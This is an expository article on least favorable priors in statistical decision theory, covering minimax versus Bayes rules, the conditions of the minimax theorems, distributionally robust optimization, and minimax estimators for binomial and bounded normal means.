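# Least favorable distributions and when robust learning coincides with Bayes-optimal learning

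## The game between a learner and nature

In statistical decision theory, a least favorable distribution is the probability distribution, among those a problem allows, under which a decision maker does worst even when they know the distribution and respond as well as possible. The concept connects two ways of deciding when the probabilities are uncertain. A Bayesian chooses one distribution over the possible situations and minimizes the average loss under it, while a cautious decision maker assumes no distribution and minimizes the loss in the worst situation. In many problems, the cautious solution is also the Bayes solution for the least favorable distribution. The central question is when this happens.

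John von Neumann proved the first general theorem behind the connection, for two-player games in which each player has finitely many options. Abraham Wald, a statistician at Columbia University, built a theory of statistics on it, and his *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950) dates the recognition of the link to 1945. Peter Huber later extended the worst-case idea to samples that contain bad data, and machine-learning researchers now use it to train models that have to cope with changed conditions. Economists have a parallel theory of choice when probabilities are ambiguous, and *Ambiguity and Robust Statistics* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2011) gives the conditions under which it is equivalent to the statisticians' version.

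### Loss, risk and two ways to choose

A doctor must decide whether to treat a patient without knowing if the patient is ill or healthy. Each decision has a *loss*, a number that measures how bad that decision is in a given state, here ill or healthy. The loss is 1 for treating a healthy patient, 4 for leaving an ill patient untreated, and 0 for the other two combinations.

A *decision rule* is a map from data to actions. Without a test result, the doctor's rule is either a single action or a lottery between the two actions, called a *randomized* rule. The *risk* of a rule is its expected loss in a fixed state. If the doctor treats with probability q, the risk is 4(1 − q) for an ill patient and q for a healthy one.

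| Rule | Risk if ill | Risk if healthy | Largest risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never treat | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Treat with probability 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Treat with probability 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Always treat | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The risks alone don't determine which rule the doctor should choose, because for any two rules in the table, the one with lower risk in one state has higher risk in the other. The doctor needs a way to combine each rule's two risks into a single number.

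One way is to average the risks over the states. A *prior* is a probability distribution over the states, here a single number p, the probability that the patient is ill. A *Bayes rule* minimizes the average risk under a given prior, and that minimum is the *Bayes risk*. The other way is to look only at the last column. A *minimax rule* makes the largest risk as small as possible, and in this example it treats with probability 0.8. A higher probability would raise the risk for healthy patients above 0.8, and a lower one would raise the risk for ill patients above 0.8. The best rule without randomization is to always treat, which has a largest risk of 1, so randomizing lowers the largest risk by 0.2.

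Wald wrote that in many problems one cannot postulate that a prior exists, and that where one does exist, the experimenter usually does not know it. He considered the minimax rule a reasonable choice in that situation. Lim and Park (2026), in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, use nearly the same definitions as Wald, with payoffs in place of losses. They also treat a variant based on *regret*, the shortfall relative to someone who knew the state. Under a single prior, minimizing average loss and minimizing average regret lead to the same rule, but minimizing worst-case loss and minimizing worst-case regret can lead to different rules. For the doctor they lead to the same rule, because the right action has zero loss in either state.

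### Who moves first

Wald recast the statistical problem as a zero-sum game between the learner (the doctor, or in Wald's terms the experimenter), who picks a rule, and an opponent he called Nature, who picks the state. The risk is the learner's loss and Nature's gain. A prior is then a randomized move by Nature. Treating Nature as hostile is a device for computing worst cases. Wald admitted that the analogy fails at one point, since "we can hardly say that Nature wishes to maximize" the risk, but he found it "perhaps not unreasonable" for an experimenter who does not know Nature's choice to act as if it did. *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory* (Grünwald and Dawid, 2004) assumes that Nature takes no account of the learner's action, and has both players move at the same time.

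Although the moves are simultaneous, it helps to ask what would happen if one player moved first and the other saw the move. Suppose the doctor goes first and announces a rule. Nature responds with the state in which that rule has the larger risk, so the doctor can do no better than the minimax rule and pays 0.8. (Nature sees the probability of treatment here, but not the outcome of the lottery.)

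Now suppose Nature moves first and announces p. Treating the patient then has an expected loss of 1 − p, and not treating has an expected loss of 4p. The doctor chooses the action with the smaller expected loss, so the Bayes risk is the smaller of 4p and 1 − p. It rises from zero at p = 0, where everyone is healthy, to 0.8 at p = 0.2, then falls back to zero at p = 1. Nature's best choice is therefore p = 0.2, the *least favorable prior*, meaning the prior with the largest Bayes risk.

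Both orders give 0.8, so neither player would gain from seeing the other's move. The rule q = 0.8 and the prior p = 0.2 form a *saddle point*, meaning each is a best reply to the other. The cautious doctor acts like a Bayesian who believes one patient in five is ill.

The value of the game when the learner moves first (the *minimax* value) is always at least its value when Nature moves first (the *maximin* value). This is because the largest risk of any rule is at least its average risk under any prior, and that average is at least the Bayes risk of the prior. The difference between the two values is the *duality gap*. A doctor who may not randomize faces a gap of 0.2, because the best fixed action has a worst-case risk of 1 while the largest Bayes risk under any prior is 0.8. Minimax theorems give conditions under which the gap is zero.

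A Bayes rule against the least favorable prior is not necessarily minimax. At the least favorable prior, p = 0.2, the two actions have the same expected loss, so every rule is a Bayes rule, including the rule that always treats, whose worst-case loss is 1.

The name can also cause confusion, because the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Least-favourable distribution* first uses the term for the prior that is worst for one given decision. For a doctor who always treats, that prior is p = 0, which gives an average loss of 1. But a doctor who knew that p = 0 would treat nobody and lose nothing, so p = 0 is about as favorable as a prior can be. It is a *worst-case distribution for a fixed model*, and *least favorable* is better kept for the distribution that is worst after the learner has responded.

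### Why the Bayes risk is concave

The Bayes risk in the example is shaped like a tent. In every problem of this kind, the Bayes risk curve is *concave*, meaning that the chord between any two of its points never rises above it, so it has no dips. For a fixed rule, the average risk is p times the risk if ill plus (1 − p) times the risk if healthy, which is a straight line in p. The Bayes risk at p is the height of the lowest of these lines at p, and taking the lowest of many straight lines always gives a concave curve.

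Another reason is that blending two priors hides from the learner which of them applies, and losing that information can never lower the Bayes risk. Suppose patients come in equal numbers from two wards, one with no illness and one in which 40% are ill. A doctor who knows the ward has an expected loss of 0 on the first and 0.6 on the second, or 0.3 on average. A doctor who does not know the ward faces an illness probability of p = 0.2 and has an expected loss of 0.8.

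At any p with a single best rule, the slope of the curve equals that rule's risk if the patient is ill minus its risk if the patient is healthy. At a smooth peak the slope is zero, so the Bayes rule there has equal risk in both states. The doctor's peak is a kink, where the slope jumps from 4 (never treat) to −1 (always treat). Mixing the two rules with weights 0.2 and 0.8 makes the slopes cancel, which again gives the minimax rule. Schniter (2002), in *Minimax Risk and Rule*, states more generally that two-state problems require randomization only when the curve has a kink at the least favorable prior.

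Now suppose the doctor has a test that comes back positive for 90% of ill patients and 20% of healthy ones. The rule "treat if positive" has risk 0.4 for the ill (4 times the 10% it misses) and 0.2 for the healthy. This adds a new line, 0.2 + 0.2p, which passes below the peak of the old tent. The Bayes risk now peaks where this line meets 1 − p, at p = 2/3, with a value of 1/3. The minimax rule treats every patient who tests positive and one in six of those who test negative, which gives a risk of 1/3 in both states. The test has moved the least favorable prior from 20% ill to 67% ill, although nobody has learned anything new about how common the illness is. Lim and Park stress that a least favorable prior belongs to a particular decision problem and depends on the criterion and the available rules. An ordinary Bayesian's prior describes that person's beliefs, which don't change when the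 doctor gets a better test.

Concavity also makes the maximum easier to search for, because every local maximum of a concave function is also a global maximum. Lyapunov remarks in *Statistical game* that the maximin is often easier to find than the minimax. *Sharp Minimax Theory for Randomized Experiments* (2026) uses this approach. It maximizes a concave Bayes risk over priors on a finite set of states, then takes the Bayes estimator for the maximizing prior as the minimax estimator.

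Montiel Olea and Zubova (2026), in *Approximate Minimax Estimation of a Bounded Normal Mean via Stochastic Mirror Ascent*, take a similar approach to the classical problem of estimating a normal mean that must lie between −m and m. They replace the interval with a grid of points and adjust the prior step by step to increase the Bayes risk. Each step uses the current Bayes estimator's risk at each grid point to shift the prior's weight toward points where that estimator does badly. In their simulations, the resulting estimator reduces the worst-case risk by about 6% to 18% relative to the best linear estimator, and no method could reduce it by more than 20%.

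### Two things nature may choose

So far, Nature has picked one patient's condition. In most statistical problems the unknown is a probability distribution, so "distribution" can mean either the unknown or a distribution over the possible unknowns.

Suppose the patient comes from a town where an unknown share θ of the people are ill. Each value of θ gives a distribution over patients. *A unified decision model for Bayesian ambiguity and non-affine statistics* (2026) calls distributions at this level *first-order models*, which describe the randomness of what will happen. A prior over θ is one level higher because it is a distribution over distributions. In Wald's statistics, Nature's pure move is a distribution from a given class, and its randomized move is a prior over that class.

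*Distributionally robust optimization* (DRO) usually works at the lower level. In *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) describe it as the search for decisions that perform best under the worst distribution in an *ambiguity set*, the family of distributions consistent with what the decision maker knows. In machine learning, this set typically contains distributions over examples, and the decision is a trained model. Nature then chooses a data distribution directly, without a prior.

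For one decision without further data, a prior over distributions gives every rule the same expected loss as a single distribution, the average of those distributions weighted by the prior. Suppose the doctor knows only that θ lies between 0.1 and 0.3. Treating with probability q has expected loss 0.4 + 0.5q at θ = 0.1 and 1.2 − 0.5q at θ = 0.3. If Nature puts a prior of one half on each of these values, the average is 0.8 for every q, which is also the expected loss at θ = 0.2. The equivalence holds in general because, as Grünwald and Dawid prove in a lemma, the expected loss of a fixed rule is linear in the distribution.

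The agreement between the two orders of play depends on Nature being able to blend the values. If the ambiguity set contained only 0.1 and 0.3, the highest loss Nature could force by moving first would be 0.7, by announcing 0.3 to a doctor who would then treat. A doctor moving first would still face a worst-case loss of 0.8. Allowing Nature to choose a prior over the two values would close this 0.1 gap, as would adding all the values between them to the set.

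The ambiguity set also determines where the least favorable distribution lies. If the doctor knows that θ is between 0.3 and 0.6, the peak at 0.2 is excluded, and the least favorable value is the nearest edge, 0.3. The minimax rule is then to treat, with a worst-case loss of 0.7, and the doctor does not need to randomize. A prior over θ and a fixed blend describe the same problem for a single decision, but not once the doctor can study records of earlier patients from the same town, because those records carry information about θ only under the prior.

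*Automatic Outlier Rectification via Optimal Transport* (2024) distinguishes DRO from robust statistics by when the adversary acts. The DRO adversary acts after training, with full access to the model, and changes the conditions the model will meet. The adversary in robust statistics corrupts the sample before the statistician sees it. *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (2024) points out that the statistician in the second setting has some reason for optimism, because the adversary has already moved and the sample still holds information about the true distribution, so the statistician can try to clean it. A DRO learner can't do this because the adversary hasn't acted yet. To find a least favorable distribution for the DRO learner, one reverses the order and has the adversary commit to a distribution before training. If the reversal leaves the value of the game unchanged,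 the cautious model is also Bayes-optimal for that distribution. If the value drops, the model may still be Bayes-optimal, as always treating is for the doctor who may not randomize, but this is not guaranteed.

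## Minimax theorems: when the order of play does not matter

The doctor's two values are both 0.8 in a problem with two states and two actions, where the doctor may use any lottery to choose an action. Most statistical problems have infinitely many states and rules, and whether the two values agree in those problems depends on conditions that mathematicians worked out between 1928 and 1958.

One half of the comparison needs no conditions: the maximin value never exceeds the minimax value. Write R(δ, θ) for the risk of a rule δ in state θ, r(δ, π) for its average risk under a prior π, and B(π) for the Bayes risk. For every rule and every prior,

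B(π) ≤ r(δ, π) ≤ sup R(δ, θ),

where "sup" (supremum) is the largest risk over all states, or the level that the risks approach if no state reaches it. The left end depends only on the prior and the right end only on the rule, so even the highest Bayes risk is at most the lowest worst-case risk. The difficulty lies in the reverse inequality.

### Finite games and a separating line

Von Neumann's 1928 theorem covers zero-sum games in which each player has a finite list of options and may randomize over it. In every such game, the two values are equal and some pair of randomized strategies forms a saddle point. *On General Minimax Theorems* (Sion, 1958) restates the theorem in terms of a bilinear function on two simplices. A simplex is the set of all probability distributions over a finite list, and *bilinear* means that the expected loss is linear in each player's probabilities when the other's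 are fixed. In 1945, Wald extended the result to games in which only one player's list is finite.

We can see why the theorem holds by plotting each of the doctor's rules as a point whose coordinates are its risk for an ill patient and its risk for a healthy one. Never treating is the point (4, 0), always treating is (0, 1), and the lotteries between them fill the segment joining these points. The points whose coordinates are both at most s form a quadrant with its corner at (s, s). As s grows, the quadrant first touches the segment when s = 0.8, at the point (0.8, 0.8), which represents the minimax rule.

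The segment and the quadrant are both *convex*, meaning that each contains the whole line between any two of its points. Two convex sets that only touch can be separated by a straight line, which here is 0.2x + 0.8y = 0.8. The coefficients are nonnegative and sum to one, so they form a prior under which 20% of patients are ill. Every rule lies on or above the line, so its average risk under that prior is at least 0.8. The maximin value is therefore at least 0.8, and since it cannot exceed the minimax value, the two are equal and this prior is least favorable.

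In lecture notes on decision theory, Hult proves the general case for finitely many states in the same way, with one dimension per state. If the loss has a lower bound, the values agree and a least favorable prior exists. If the set of achievable risks also contains its lower boundary, a minimax rule exists.

The argument fails without lotteries, because the doctor's only rules are then the two endpoints of the segment. The quadrant has to grow to s = 1 before it touches either endpoint, but no prior gives both endpoints an average risk above 0.8. The duality gap of 0.2 is due entirely to the missing segment between them.

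### The larger number game

The theorem can fail when the players have infinitely many options, even if both randomize. Suppose the learner and Nature each name a positive integer. Whoever names the larger one receives 1 from the other, and neither pays if they tie. *All Games Have Equilibria* (2026) traces this game to a 1945 paper by Wald.

Suppose the learner goes first and announces a probability distribution over the integers. The probabilities sum to one, so some integer N exceeds the learner's number with probability greater than 99%. Nature names N and gains more than 0.98 on average. The same argument works for any probability below 100%, so the learner's worst-case loss is 1 whichever distribution they announce. If Nature goes first, the learner can bring their loss as close to −1 as they like by the same argument. The minimax value is +1 and the maximin value is −1, which is the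 widest gap these payoffs allow.

The cause is a missing limit. Consider the strategies "name 1", "name 2", "name 3" and so on. Each does at least as well as the last against any number the opponent might name, but the sequence doesn't approach any distribution over the integers, because the probability of each integer ends up at zero. A set is *compact*, roughly, if some part of every sequence in it approaches a member of the set, so the set of distributions over the integers is not compact. If both players could also name infinity, both would do so and the game would be a tie.

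Holzman (2025), in *The Minimax Property in Infinite Two-Person Win-Lose Games*, considers games that always end with one winner and one loser. He shows that the values agree in such a game, and in every smaller game made by deleting some of the players' options, exactly when none of these games has the structure of the larger-number game.

Some theorists have tried to supply the missing limit by allowing *finitely additive* probabilities, which can assign probability zero to each integer and probability one to the set of all integers. Capraro (2011), in *Solution of Wald's game using loadings and allowed strategies*, points out that the value then depends on the order of averaging. A player with such a distribution beats any fixed number with probability one, so the player whose number is averaged first has the advantage. *All Games Have Equilibria* finds equilibria under these probabilities,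 but their payoffs cover the whole range from −1 to +1, so the game still has no definite value.

### What Kneser and Sion assume

Hellmuth Kneser's theorem of 1952 needs compactness for only one of the players. In the form that Simons, in *Minimax Theorems and Their Proofs*, gives it, and with the learner as that player, it has four hypotheses:

- The learner's rules and Nature's priors both form convex sets, so that each player can blend any two options.
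- The average risk is linear in the rule and in the prior, so that a blend has the blended risk.
- The set of rules is compact.
- The risk is *lower semicontinuous* in the rule. If a sequence of rules approaches a limit, the limit's risk is no higher than the level the risks approach, so the risk can't jump up at the last moment.

The values then agree and a minimax rule exists. Nature's set needs no notion of distance or limit at all.

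A short proof shows where each hypothesis is used. Let V be the maximin value, and for each state consider the set of rules whose risk in that state is at most V. For any finite list of states, convexity and linearity make the set of achievable risks on the list convex, so the separating argument gives a prior on the list whose Bayes risk equals the minimax value for the list. No prior has a Bayes risk above V, so this minimax value is at most V. Compactness and semicontinuity ensure that some rule attains it, and that rule has risk at most V in every state on the list.

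The last step goes from finite lists of states to all states. Semicontinuity makes each collection of rules closed, meaning that it contains its own limits. In a compact set, if every finite group of closed collections has a member in common, then all of them do. That common rule has risk at most V in every state, so the minimax value is at most V and the rule achieves it. Frenk, Kassay and Kolumbán (2002), in *Equivalent Results in Minimax Theory*, use this property to derive Kneser's theorem and several others from von Neumann's. The larger number game fails at this step because the learner can name an integer larger than any in a finite list, but no single distribution is sure to beat every integer.

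Convexity can also come from the action set and the loss. If the action set is convex and the loss is convex in the action, as squared error is, the learner can replace a lottery over estimates with the average estimate without raising the risk in any state. Delatte (2026), in *Existence of Maximin Priors and Statistical Minimax Theorems*, uses this to show that under such losses a learner who cannot randomize does as well as one who can.

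Sion's theorem of 1958 relaxes the linearity requirement. Both sets must still be convex, and at least one must be compact. The loss must be *quasi-convex* in the learner's choice, meaning that for every level c, the choices that keep the loss at or below c form a convex set. It must be *quasi-concave* in Nature's choice, meaning that the choices that keep the loss at or above c form a convex set. A loss with one valley can be quasi-convex even where its sides curve downward, which ordinary convexity forbids. The theorem also requires a continuity condition for each player. The loss may not jump up at a limit of the learner's choices or drop at a limit of Nature's.

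Sion gives an example to show that the second condition is necessary. Nature picks a number μ and the learner a number ν, both between 0 and 1. The loss is 0 if ν = 0 and μ is below one half, or if ν = 1 and μ is at least one half. Otherwise it is 1. Both sets are compact and convex, but the value is 0 when the learner sees μ before choosing and 1 when Nature sees ν first. The condition fails at ν = 1, where the loss is 1 for every μ below one half and drops to 0 at one half. The gap would close if both players could randomize. The learner could toss a fair coin between 0 and 1, making the expected loss one half for every μ, and Nature could force the same loss by tossing a fair coin between a μ below one half and one above it.

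Kneser's theorem is usually enough for ordinary statistical decisions, because the average risk is linear in the prior and, with randomization, in the rule. Sion's theorem is useful when the learner picks a parameter without randomizing. Neither theorem covers models whose loss is not quasi-convex in their parameters, and such models can have a duality gap.

### Why a minimax rule is a Bayes rule

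Suppose now that the two values are equal, with common value V, that π\* is a least favorable prior, so B(π\*) = V, and that δ\* is any minimax rule, so its largest risk is V. Applying the chain of inequalities to this pair gives

V = B(π\*) ≤ r(δ\*, π\*) ≤ sup R(δ\*, θ) = V.

Both ends equal V, so everything in between does too. In particular, r(δ\*, π\*) = B(π\*), so δ\* has the lowest average risk possible under π\*, which makes it a Bayes rule against π\*. The same argument works for any choice of δ\* and π\*, so every minimax rule is a Bayes rule against every least favorable prior. The right-hand equality also implies that π\* puts all its weight on states where δ\* has its largest risk, since otherwise the average would fall below V.

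The converse fails because a Bayes rule for π\* satisfies only the left-hand equality. At p = 0.2, both of the doctor's actions and every lottery between them are Bayes rules with an average risk of 0.8, but all except one have a risk above 0.8 in one of the two states. To be minimax, a Bayes rule must also have a risk of at most V in every state, and Hult proves that this condition is sufficient. For a doctor who treats with probability q, the condition requires 4(1 − q) ≤ 0.8 and q ≤ 0.8, which only q = 0.8 satisfies.

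A learner who knows the least favorable prior may still not know which rule to use. The prior narrows the choice to its Bayes rules, and if there are several, the learner has to choose among them by the worst-case criterion. Delatte notes that this problem disappears when the Bayes rule for π\* is unique, because a minimax rule exists under his conditions and has to be that Bayes rule. In squared-error estimation of a normal mean, for example, the only Bayes rule is the posterior mean (the average of the parameter given the data). This uniqueness is why Montiel Olea and Zubova can look for a minimax estimator by searching over priors.

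### Equal values, a minimax rule and a least favorable prior

The derivation required that the minimax and maximin values be equal, that some rule attain the minimum, and that some prior attain the maximum. Authors often combine these conditions into one "minimax theorem", but any one of them can fail while the other two hold.

In the larger number game, only the equality fails. Every distribution the learner might announce has the same worst-case loss of 1, so all of them are minimax. For the same reason, every distribution Nature might choose is least favorable.

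A minimax rule may not exist even when the values agree. Hult gives an example in which the learner observes X, a normal variable with unknown mean θ and variance 1, and loses 1 if their guess falls below θ and nothing otherwise. The guess X + c is too low with a probability that does not depend on θ and shrinks to zero as c grows, so both values are 0. Every prior has a Bayes risk of 0 and is trivially least favorable. A minimax rule would need zero risk for every θ, but no rule achieves this because any finite guess is below some θ.

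The link between minimax and Bayes rules weakens most when no least favorable prior exists. Suppose Nature picks a positive integer n, and the learner chooses between action A, which has loss 1 − 1/n, and action B, which always has loss 1. Both actions have a worst-case loss of 1, so both are minimax. Nature can bring the Bayes risk as close to 1 as it likes by putting its weight on larger and larger n, so the minimax and maximin values are both 1. But no prior has a Bayes risk of exactly 1, and B is not a Bayes rule for any prior because A has a smaller loss in every state.

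In such cases, a minimax rule is still approximately Bayes if the two values agree at some V. For any ε > 0, some prior has a Bayes risk above V − ε. A minimax rule has an average risk of at most V under that prior, which is within ε of the Bayes risk. Action B, for example, is nearly optimal for a learner who is confident that n is huge, but it is not exactly optimal under any prior.

The most general statistical minimax theorems do not guarantee that a least favorable prior exists. Lucien Le Cam, who extended Wald's theory in 1955, found a notion of closeness between randomized rules that makes the set of all rules compact. Two rules are close if they give nearly the same averages for suitable test functions of the data and the action. Delatte combines this with Kneser's theorem into an *inf-sup theorem*. It requires the actions to form a compact metric space, the possible data distributions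 to have densities relative to a common measure (with a technical restriction on the resulting function space), and the loss to be lower semicontinuous in the action. The permitted rules must form a closed convex set and the permitted priors a convex set. Under these conditions, the minimax and maximin values are equal and a minimax rule exists. If the priors include every point mass, the worst case over priors is also the worst case over states. The theorem does not guarantee a least favorable prior because it places no compactness condition on the priors.

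The real line is not compact, so for a learner who estimates a real number, Delatte meets the requirement of compact actions by adding infinity as a possible estimate and giving it an infinite loss. This is harmless when distant guesses are already bad, as under squared error. It would not work in the larger number game, where high numbers are good, because lower semicontinuity would force infinity to be the learner's best reply to every integer, which would change the game. Adding infinity to Nature's options creates a new state that the learner has to guard against, and Delatte warns that the resulting problem is not equivalent to the original.

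To get a least favorable prior, he adds a condition on Nature's side. If the Bayes risks of a sequence of priors approach the maximin value, some subsequence must converge to a permitted prior, and the Bayes risk must not drop at the limit. A looser notion of convergence makes the first requirement easier to meet because more sequences have limits, but it also makes the Bayes risk more likely to drop at the limit.

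Bounding the unknown parameter is the simplest way to satisfy both. Wald's early theory assumed that the possible distributions form a compact set. In 1949 he acknowledged that this fails even for normal distributions with unit variance and an unrestricted mean. He thought the assumption tolerable in practice, since in applied problems one can often restrict the mean to a closed, bounded range, but he wanted a theory without it and proved that minimax rules exist under weaker conditions.

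Recent work still uses the bound and has to establish the three facts separately. *When is statistical evidence strong enough?* (2026) studies the value of collecting data about an effect of limited size, with regret in place of risk. It uses separate theorems of Wald's for the equality, the minimax strategy and the least favorable prior, then applies the chain of inequalities to conclude that the strategy is Bayes. *Exact Global Minimax Risk near Nonidentification* (2026) gets the equality from Sion's theorem, the least favorable prior from a compact set of priors, and the minimax rule from a compactness property of the set of rules. Without a bound on the parameter or some other limit on the priors, even estimating a single normal mean has no least favorable prior, although the minimax and maximin values are equal and a minimax rule exists.

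## Least favorable priors and constant-risk estimators

The minimax theorems guarantee that a saddle point exists but don't identify it. In classical estimation problems, statisticians often find one by guessing a prior, working out its Bayes rule, and checking the rule's risk in every state. If the risk never exceeds the prior's Bayes risk, the rule is minimax and the prior is least favorable.

### Why the check is sufficient

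Let δ₀ be a Bayes rule for a prior π₀, and suppose that R(δ₀, θ) ≤ B(π₀) for every θ. Hult proves the result with a chain of inequalities:

sup R(δ₀, θ) ≤ B(π₀) ≤ maximin value ≤ minimax value ≤ sup R(δ₀, θ).

The leftmost inequality holds by assumption. The maximin value is the supremum of the Bayes risk over all priors, so it is at least B(π₀). The minimax value is the infimum of the worst-case risk over all rules, so it is at most the worst-case risk of δ₀. The chain starts and ends with the same number, so all its terms are equal. Therefore δ₀ attains the minimax value and π₀ attains the maximin value.

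This proof uses no compactness or convexity assumptions, and it also shows that the two values are equal. Hoff (2013) adds in *Minimax estimation* that if δ₀ is the only Bayes rule for π₀, it is also the only minimax rule.

The check is easiest for an *equalizer rule*, which has the same risk in every state. Its average risk under any prior equals that constant risk, so an equalizer rule that is Bayes for some prior always passes. The doctor's rule of treating with probability 0.8 is an example.

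Constant risk alone does not make a rule minimax. A doctor who ignores the test result and treats 80% of patients still has a risk of 0.8 in both states. That rule is not Bayes for any prior, and the minimax risk with the test is 1/3. Hoff also warns that the risk must reach its maximum where the prior has weight, not just be constant there. If the prior is p = 0, the Bayes rule is never to treat. Its risk is constant over the only state with weight, where it is 0, but the risk for an ill patient is 4.

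### Estimating a proportion

Suppose a researcher observes X successes in n independent trials and estimates the success rate θ under squared error. The sample proportion X/n has risk θ(1 − θ)/n, which reaches its maximum of 1/(4n) at θ = 1/2, so a reasonable guess is that the least favorable prior concentrates near 1/2.

The Beta(a, b) distributions are convenient candidates. Their density is proportional to θ^(a−1)(1 − θ)^(b−1), and the Bayes estimator is (X + a)/(n + a + b), as if the researcher had already seen a successes and b failures. Its risk is its variance plus its squared bias:

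R(θ) = [nθ(1 − θ) + (a − (a + b)θ)²] / (n + a + b)².

The numerator expands to

a² + [n − 2a(a + b)]θ + [(a + b)² − n]θ².

The risk is constant if both square brackets are zero, which requires a + b = √n and a = b = √n/2. Only a² = n/4 then remains in the numerator. The estimator is (X + √n/2)/(n + √n), and its risk is

(n/4)/(n + √n)² = 1/(4(√n + 1)²)

for every θ. It is a Bayes equalizer rule, so it is minimax, and Beta(√n/2, √n/2) is least favorable.

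With n = 100, the minimax estimator adds five successes and five failures to the data, so 60 successes give an estimate of 65/110, or about 0.591. Its risk is 0.00207 for every true rate θ, compared with a maximum of 0.0025 for the sample proportion. But the sample proportion has lower risk when θ is more than about 0.21 from one half. At θ = 0.1, for example, its risk is 0.0009, less than half that of the minimax estimator.

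| Trials | Least favorable prior | Minimax risk | Largest risk of X/n | Minimax estimator is better if θ is within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 0.0625 | 0.25 | 0.43 of one half |
| 25 | Beta(2.5, 2.5) | 0.00694 | 0.01 | 0.28 of one half |
| 100 | Beta(5, 5) | 0.00207 | 0.0025 | 0.21 of one half |
| 10,000 | Beta(50, 50) | 0.0000245 | 0.000025 | 0.07 of one half |

The least favorable prior is widest with one trial and becomes more concentrated around one half as the number of trials grows. This dependence on the number of trials makes it hard to interpret as anyone's belief about θ. The minimax estimator's advantage over the sample proportion also shrinks. With 10,000 trials, its worst-case risk is only 2% lower, and its risk is higher for most values of θ.

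The minimax estimator is unique here, but the least favorable prior isn't. The Bayes estimate after x successes is the prior average of θ^(x+1)(1 − θ)^(n−x) divided by the prior average of θ^x(1 − θ)^(n−x). Both averages involve powers of θ no higher than n + 1, so the estimator depends only on the prior's first n + 1 moments, as Hoff notes. Every prior that shares those moments with Beta(√n/2, √n/2) is also least favorable. For a single trial, a prior with probability one half on each of the rates 0.146 and 0.854 has the same mean and variance as Beta(0.5, 0.5). Both priors give an estimate of 3/4 after a success and 1/4 after a failure.

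The least favorable prior also depends on the loss. If the researcher divides the squared error by θ(1 − θ), so that errors count for more when the true rate θ is near 0 or 1, the sample proportion has a constant risk of 1/n. Because it is also the Bayes estimator under the uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), it is minimax, and the uniform prior is least favorable for every n.

### When no estimator has constant risk

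Hoff applies the method to a problem where the equalizer shortcut fails. Two groups of n trials each have success rates θx and θy, and the researcher estimates θy − θx from the success counts X and Y. The natural estimator, the difference between the two minimax estimates, has a worst-case risk of 0.0083 for n = 100. This occurs when one rate is 0 and the other is 1, because each estimate is pulled toward one half and the two errors add up.

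No multiple c(Y − X) has constant risk over all pairs of rates, but with c = √(2n)/(n(√(2n) + 1)), the risk is constant along the line θx + θy = 1 and lower everywhere else. On this line, a success in the Y group and a failure in the X group both have probability θy, so the data amount to a single binomial sample of 2n trials. A Beta prior on θy with both parameters equal to √(2n)/2 makes c(Y − X) the Bayes estimator. This prior puts all its weight where the risk is largest, so the estimator is minimax. For n = 100, its worst-case risk is 0.0044, about half that of the difference between the two groups' separate minimax estimates.

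The same reasoning extends a minimax result from a small class of distributions to a larger one. If a rule is minimax over the small class and its worst-case risk is no higher over the larger class, it is minimax there too, because enlarging the class can't lower any other rule's worst-case risk. Suppose the n observations can take any values between 0 and 1, from an unknown distribution with mean θ. The variance of such a distribution is at most θ(1 − θ), and only a distribution on the values 0 and 1 reaches that limit. The binomial estimator, applied to the sum of the observations, therefore has its highest risk on 0–1 data and remains minimax. So even for the larger class, there is a least favorable prior that uses only distributions on 0 and 1.

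### A normal mean without bounds

Now suppose the learner observes a single normal variable X with unknown mean θ and variance 1, again under squared error. The estimator X has risk 1 for every θ, which makes it a natural candidate for a minimax rule. But X is not the Bayes estimator for any prior, so the check doesn't apply.

No prior is least favorable in this problem. Koenker and Gu (2026), in *Robustifying Empirical Bayes*, derive an identity due to Lawrence Brown that shows why:

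B(π) = 1 − I(π).

Here I(π) is the *Fisher information* of the distribution of X when θ is drawn from π. It is the average squared slope of the log density of X, so it is zero only if the density is flat. A density that is flat over the whole real line can't integrate to one, so every prior has a Bayes risk below 1.

The Bayes risk can still be made arbitrarily close to 1. Under a normal prior with mean 0 and variance τ², the Bayes estimator is τ²X/(1 + τ²) and the Bayes risk is τ²/(1 + τ²), which is 0.5 for τ = 1, 0.99 for τ = 10 and 0.9999 for τ = 100. X is therefore minimax by a version of the sufficiency theorem for sequences of priors. The worst-case risk of any estimator is at least the Bayes risk of every prior in the sequence, so it is at least 1, and X achieves exactly 1. The same argument shows that X is minimax in higher dimensions, although in three or more dimensions other estimators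 have lower risk than X at every θ.

This sequence does not converge to any prior, because the probability of any bounded interval shrinks to zero as τ grows. Under a looser notion of convergence that Delatte examines, it converges to a measure with no mass. That measure has Bayes risk 0, so the Bayes risk falls from nearly 1 to 0 at the limit.

Bounding the variance instead of the mean gives a minimax result for a much larger class. Hoff considers n observations from any distribution with variance at most M. The sample mean has risk at most M/n, and every estimator has worst-case risk at least M/n even if we consider only normal distributions with variance M, so the sample mean is minimax. Without a bound on the variance, every estimator has infinite worst-case risk and is therefore minimax, so the criterion can't distinguish between them.

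### A normal mean between −m and m

Casella and Strawderman (1981), in *Estimating a Bounded Normal Mean*, proved that if the learner knows that θ lies between −m and m, and m is small, a prior with probability one half on each endpoint is least favorable. An observation X multiplies the odds of m against −m by e^(2mX), so the posterior mean is m·tanh(mX), an S-shaped function of X that stays between −m and m.

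By symmetry, the risk is the same at both endpoints, so the prior passes the check if no value between them has a higher risk. Dou and van Eeden (2009) report in *Comparisons of the Performances of Estimators of a Bounded Normal Mean* that this holds for m up to about 1.0567. At that limit, the risk at θ = 0 has risen to equal the risk at the endpoints. For m = 1, Koenker and Gu give a worst-case risk of about 0.45. The best linear estimator, X/2, has a worst-case risk of 0.5.

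A simpler way to use the bound is to report X when it falls inside the interval and the nearest endpoint otherwise. Dou and van Eeden note that the two-point Bayes rule has lower risk than this clipped estimator when m ≤ 1. They also prove that even an estimator that always returns 0 is better than clipping when m is below about 0.52.

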